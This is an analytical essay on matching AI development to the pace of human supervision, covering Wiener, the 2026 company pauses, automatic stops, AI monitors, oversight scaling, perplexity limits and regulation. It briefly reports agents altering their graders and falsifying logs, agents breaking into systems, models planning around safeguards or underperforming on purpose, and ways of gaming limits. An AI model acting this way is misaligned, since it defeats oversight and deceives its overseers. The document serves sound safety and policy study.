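Wiener seemed to concede part of the opposing case. When asked in the 1964 interview whether it was too late to halt automation, he compared computers to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate and called them "an irreversible piece of knowledge", because people could never again destroy the possibility of using them.

But he distinguished having the knowledge from using it. People had to decide whether to use the machines, he said. They had restrained technical advances before, and they need not use a new weapon as soon as they have made it. In the same article Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared computing to a river that people cannot stop but can control with dams. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly treats loss of control as avoidable. He writes that stopping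 AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that its risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

Knowledge that can't be unlearned makes restraint harder, because people have to keep refusing to hand over control. Suppose the chance of a permanent handover is 5% in any one year. If that chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of a handover within fifty years is about 92%, even though people could have refused every time.

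The yearly chance could change, however. Countries have known how to make nuclear weapons since 1945 and have not used one in war since August of that year. AI may be harder to restrain. A bomb needs rare materials, but anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that companies can still refuse is that some did. Anthropic disclosed the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, and it had not released the model when Axios described them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each risked losing customers to the other.

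A company in a simple prisoner's dilemma would never slow down alone, so the pauses count against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. It may also matter that Anthropic paused too, since the prisoner's dilemma predicts it would have used OpenAI's pause to race ahead. But Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with, so it might have paused whatever OpenAI did.

The companies gave up little by pausing, compared with what a real slowdown would require. The pauses were short, each covered only part of the company's work, and they came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A reputation for caution may also have helped the companies, which were about to sell shares. Nolan writes that the two companies seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left.

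A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the July statement, but hoped that next time companies would act before "any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who later co-founded a safety standards organisation, told Nolan that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Ad hoc pauses depend on the same executives making the same choice again, perhaps when a rival is ahead and nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

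## Ways to match the machine's pace to human supervision

Ad hoc pauses give supervisors time to catch up, but only after somebody has decided to stop the machine. According to premise 4, nothing closes the gap between the machine's pace and the supervisor's. One arrangement that reliably closes it for a given machine would make the premise false for that machine. People could settle the machine's purpose before they start it, make it stop automatically at preset limits, set other machines to watch it, or slow its development until they can check it. People already do all of these with ordinary machines, but it is an open question how well they work with capable machines that learn.

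### Getting the purpose right first

Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt must be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A car's airbag meets this condition. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a driver to approve it, and drivers welcome that speed because engineers know when an airbag should inflate and have tested that it does.

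Wiener's examples of the opposite case come from stories about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official soon arrives from the factory where his son works and tells him that the machinery has killed the son and the company is offering £200 in consolation. The man got what he asked for, but his wish left out everything he took for granted. Wiener expected such results in real life whenever people work with something "essentially foreign" to them and don't fully convey their purpose. His other example, the sorcerer's apprentice, adds the problem of time. The apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If he had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

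Developers of language models have a further difficulty because they do not write the purpose down. They reward outputs that score well, using the score as a proxy for what they want. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests in July 2026, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A developer who looked only at the grades would have thought the agents were doing well.

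Testing can reveal a wrong purpose, but rare failures take a great many tests to find. Suppose a machine has a probability p of doing something disastrous on any one task. The chance that n independent test tasks all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a machine passes n tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n tasks. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is one failure in 1,000 tasks. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean tests. A faster machine needs a lower failure rate because it does more tasks in the same time. A person who does ten tasks a day and fails once in a million tasks will fail about once in 270 years, but a machine that does a million tasks a day will fail about once a day at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the machine stays the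 same after testing, though a learning machine may change.

AI developers do not think they have met Wiener's condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people want. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of alignment, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

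Some developers therefore try to add a simpler purpose, which is to accept correction. A draft code of conduct that Microsoft AI published in the same month forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. If a model reliably obeyed these rules, its developer could get the main purpose slightly wrong and fix it later. Testing whether a model follows a handful of rules is also easier than testing whether it respects everything people care about. But the approach works only if people have time to intervene, and even a perfectly obedient machine could finish an irreversible task in one second, before anyone could order it to stop.

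Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who, he supposed, must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison is weak evidence, because those slaves had purposes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and a machine need not have any.

Even perfect alignment would make loss of control harmless without preventing it. People who changed their minds about what they wanted would still need some way to change the machine. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

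### Automatic stops

A second approach is to accept that mistakes will happen and limit the damage they can do. Designers choose a quantity to measure, a limit, an action to take when the machine reaches the limit, and a condition for starting again. The five-second pause that interrupted the Flash Crash worked this way. This automates noticing and acting, the two steps at which people are slowest. People can then work out what happened during the pause, when the machine can do no further damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that people write the rule while they are calm, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

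Halts can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day of trading under the rule and again on the fourth, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt stops them. AI developers could react similarly to a limit on training by starting their largest runs just before it takes effect.

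The greater difficulty with AI is choosing what to measure. A stock exchange has prices, which everyone can see and which fall when something goes wrong. No single number does the same for an AI agent, so a designer would have to combine several partial measures.

| What triggers the stop | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent or orders placed | Runaway trading, as at Knight Capital | Harm that costs the operator nothing |
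| Deletions per hour | An agent clearing out a whole file system | One very damaging deletion |
| Attempts to reach blocked network addresses | An agent looking for a way out of a test | An agent that finds an open route first time |
| Time since a person last renewed permission | An agent that everyone has forgotten | Harm done before the permission expires |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner and an expiry date, on which it would stop unless someone renewed it. If a supervisor was slow to act, the agent would then stop instead of continuing by default. They also propose a supervisor who could halt certain steps in development, such as starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power or letting agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated system for testing. These triggers are easier to define because each is a decision that people make at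 a particular moment.

A trigger for agents also has to avoid stopping harmless work. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, one action in a million is dangerous, and the trigger catches every dangerous action but also fires on one harmless action in 10,000. It will cause about ten false stops a day and one justified stop every ten days, so only about 1% of the stops will be justified. An engineer who is used to restarting the agent after false alarms will probably restart it after a real one too. A looser limit would cause fewer false alarms, but the trigger would then miss some dangerous actions.

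The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how developers can connect such triggers to monitoring, so that worrying behaviour sets off either an automatic safeguard or a human review. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and decided not to resume them until it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. People ordered this pause after the agents had already acted, so it is not evidence that automatic triggers work, but it is a good example of setting a restart condition, which many of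 the companies' promises to pause lack.

An automatic stop may also fail because the machine learns to stay below the limit. Unlike the prices that trigger a trading halt on an exchange, an AI agent may read about its own safeguards, and a United Nations scientific panel warned that today's safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand and plan around them. A thousand agents could also do serious harm together while each stayed within its own limit. Some machines, such as a drone in flight or the control system of a chemical plant, are dangerous to stop suddenly, so designers also need to give them a safe state to return to.

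When a system acts too fast for anyone to respond, Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat the decision to run it as itself irreversible. They would not allow the system to run unless two people had approved it beforehand.

### Machines that watch machines

A second machine can watch the first at the same pace. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and written plans. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. This is strong evidence against premise 4 for ordinary mistakes. It is weaker evidence about a capable agent trying to get past the check, because Anthropic, not such an agent, chose the commands.

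People still have to check the AI monitor's work. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising work that people could not check by themselves, by having AI systems direct them to the small part that matters. Suppose a model writes two million words in an hour and a monitor marks 0.1% of them as suspicious. A person can read those 2,000 words in a little over eight minutes. If she also examines 500 unmarked passages chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all the unmarked passages are bad. That error rate may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but it is too high for serious errors such as deleting a customer database.

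Another method is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge and each tries to show where the other has gone wrong. If they disagree about whether a 1,000-line program contains an error, the judge can ask which half contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten such questions one line remains, and the judge only has to assess that line. The method fails if the judge cannot understand the line, if the error comes from the way hundreds of harmless lines work together, or if both systems overlook the error.

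Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. They had language models of varying ability play four games that represent supervision, and worked out how performance in each game depended on general ability. From this they calculated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system were rated 400 points above its supervisor.

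| Game | Successful supervision at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a weakness deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the supervised system becomes stronger. They come from a mathematical model fitted to games, so they do not predict how well any real company's monitoring would work. Real supervisors also have advantages that these games leave out, such as controlling what the supervised system can access. But the large gap between debate and the other games suggests that success depends heavily on the task. Supervising a coding agent is also much more like finding hidden weaknesses in code, where the success rate was only 10%, than like debate.

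The figures already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Whether stages help depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it. Suppose the chance of success at each stage follows the standard Elo formula,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((gap − advantage)/400)),

where the advantage is how many points the easier task of checking is worth to the supervisor. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For a total gap of 400 points, this gives the following results.

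| Number of equal stages | No advantage in checking | Advantage of 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |

Without an advantage, each extra stage only adds another chance to fail. If there is an advantage, two stages are better than one, but four are worse than either. A chain of supervising machines can therefore be useful without being reliable. In this example, the chance of success never exceeds one half, however many stages are used.

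Using several monitors at once is similarly limited, because they may miss the same dangerous commands. If two monitors each miss 11% of these commands independently, only 1.2% will get past both. But if the second is a copy of the first, it will miss the same 11%, and the company will be paying for a monitor that adds no protection. Models from different developers may be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. The institute also reported in December 2026 that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

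### Time to build and time to check

Developers could also slow down until checking keeps up, so that understanding develops in step with performance, as Wiener wrote it should. This would help the other methods too. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last one people have checked, they can learn more about it from earlier test results, and the capability gap between it and a trusted model is smaller.

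Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish two numbers for each new generation of AI system, to show whether checking is keeping up with development. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope it had to set before starting. They chose to measure checking rather than understanding because a review with a set scope has an end point, which understanding may lack.

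Suppose a model takes four months to build and six months to check, and the developer begins the next model as soon as one is ready. After two years it has finished six models, and a single team has reviewed three. Hiring more teams would clear this backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat any ratio between the two numbers as a danger line, since a review's length does not show how good it is. They are more concerned with review debt, their term for the unanswered questions about one generation that a developer carries into the next. They therefore propose that each developer also publish, in advance, what it must complete before it takes the next important step. In their example, a developer that had to finish each review before it began training again would produce a model every ten months instead of every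 four. A company that accepted such a long delay alone would fall behind its competitors, so they ask companies only to publish the numbers and the rule at first, and would make the rule binding once enough companies had signed a contract.

Publishing the numbers takes little effort, but a developer could easily manipulate them by starting the first clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it was bound to finish on time. The proposed remedy is for an independent supervisor to keep both clocks and the original records. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older practices, such as quarantine, which kept ships waiting outside a harbour because people could not check them as fast as they arrived. They admit that these practices are "principles, not proof", because people developed them for slower risks, mostly within one country. Three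 of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

### A limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting what AI systems can do instead of how quickly companies build them. AI companies would agree on how far a system's abilities may exceed people's, and could raise the limit as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, so it would tie the pace of AI to the pace of supervision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check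 that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They suggested perplexity as the measure. During pre-training a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text by giving each possible token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten tokens. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this skill at prediction underlies most of what modern AI can do, and that perplexity would let people compare developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity remained a useful measure of progress while many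 benchmarks became obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, includes his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability.

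| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third was that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unwanted aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

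These objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but limiting it might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined models whose weights are public and estimated that ability at a given perplexity rises 52% as fast as the ability of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. METR judged that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, so halving it would roughly restore the pace from before October 2025. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for these companies, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into the other methods.

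*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat a perplexity limit. It could build a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who could read the company's training methods and data.

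Larsen and colleagues are more worried about progress that builds up unused. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to raise it, a single model might incorporate a year's worth of improvements, which supervisors would find harder to handle than steady progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from a sudden jump later, and companies might keep the limit or raise it only gradually. They would prefer to restrict progress in training methods as well.

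Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second measure is the most relevant to control because it concerns whether supervisors can still see what a model is doing. A model might distort this measure by performing badly on purpose, which it cannot easily do with a loss that its developer calculates during training.

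### Governments at the speed of trees

A limit that companies can abandon at will needs to be backed by law, but legislatures act more slowly than almost any other supervisor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while two hobbits try to rouse him against an army cutting down his forest. Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

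He thought that governments often have good reasons to be slow, since they should not use their grave powers hastily. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers of AI would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies only to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026 he believed the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

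The law Amodei proposed is modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified outside body. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block a model's release, or reverse it, if the results were bad enough. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

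This design partly solves the problem of the slow legislature, because Congress would have to act only once, to give an agency the power to stop a release. The agency could then revise the tests as models changed. Tests written into the law might be out of date before it took effect.

A check before release would still miss some of the most serious incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and testing, before any decision about release. The AI Security Institute observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing AI. Amodei's later proposals go further in this direction and include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*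 (2026).

The US government has moved faster by relying on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety that contained no dates. On 3 December, they agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the reviews by company boards and the standards for internal controls are due in January 2027.

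The accord will have taken three months from signature to first deadline, far less than most laws, but it gave up enforcement for that speed. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing a date. Auditors can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but under the accord the companies hire them. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such outside evaluators with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from asking questions to issuing orders and, eventually, freezing a product. An auditor without those powers may find a fault in time and still have to wait for the company to decide how to respond.
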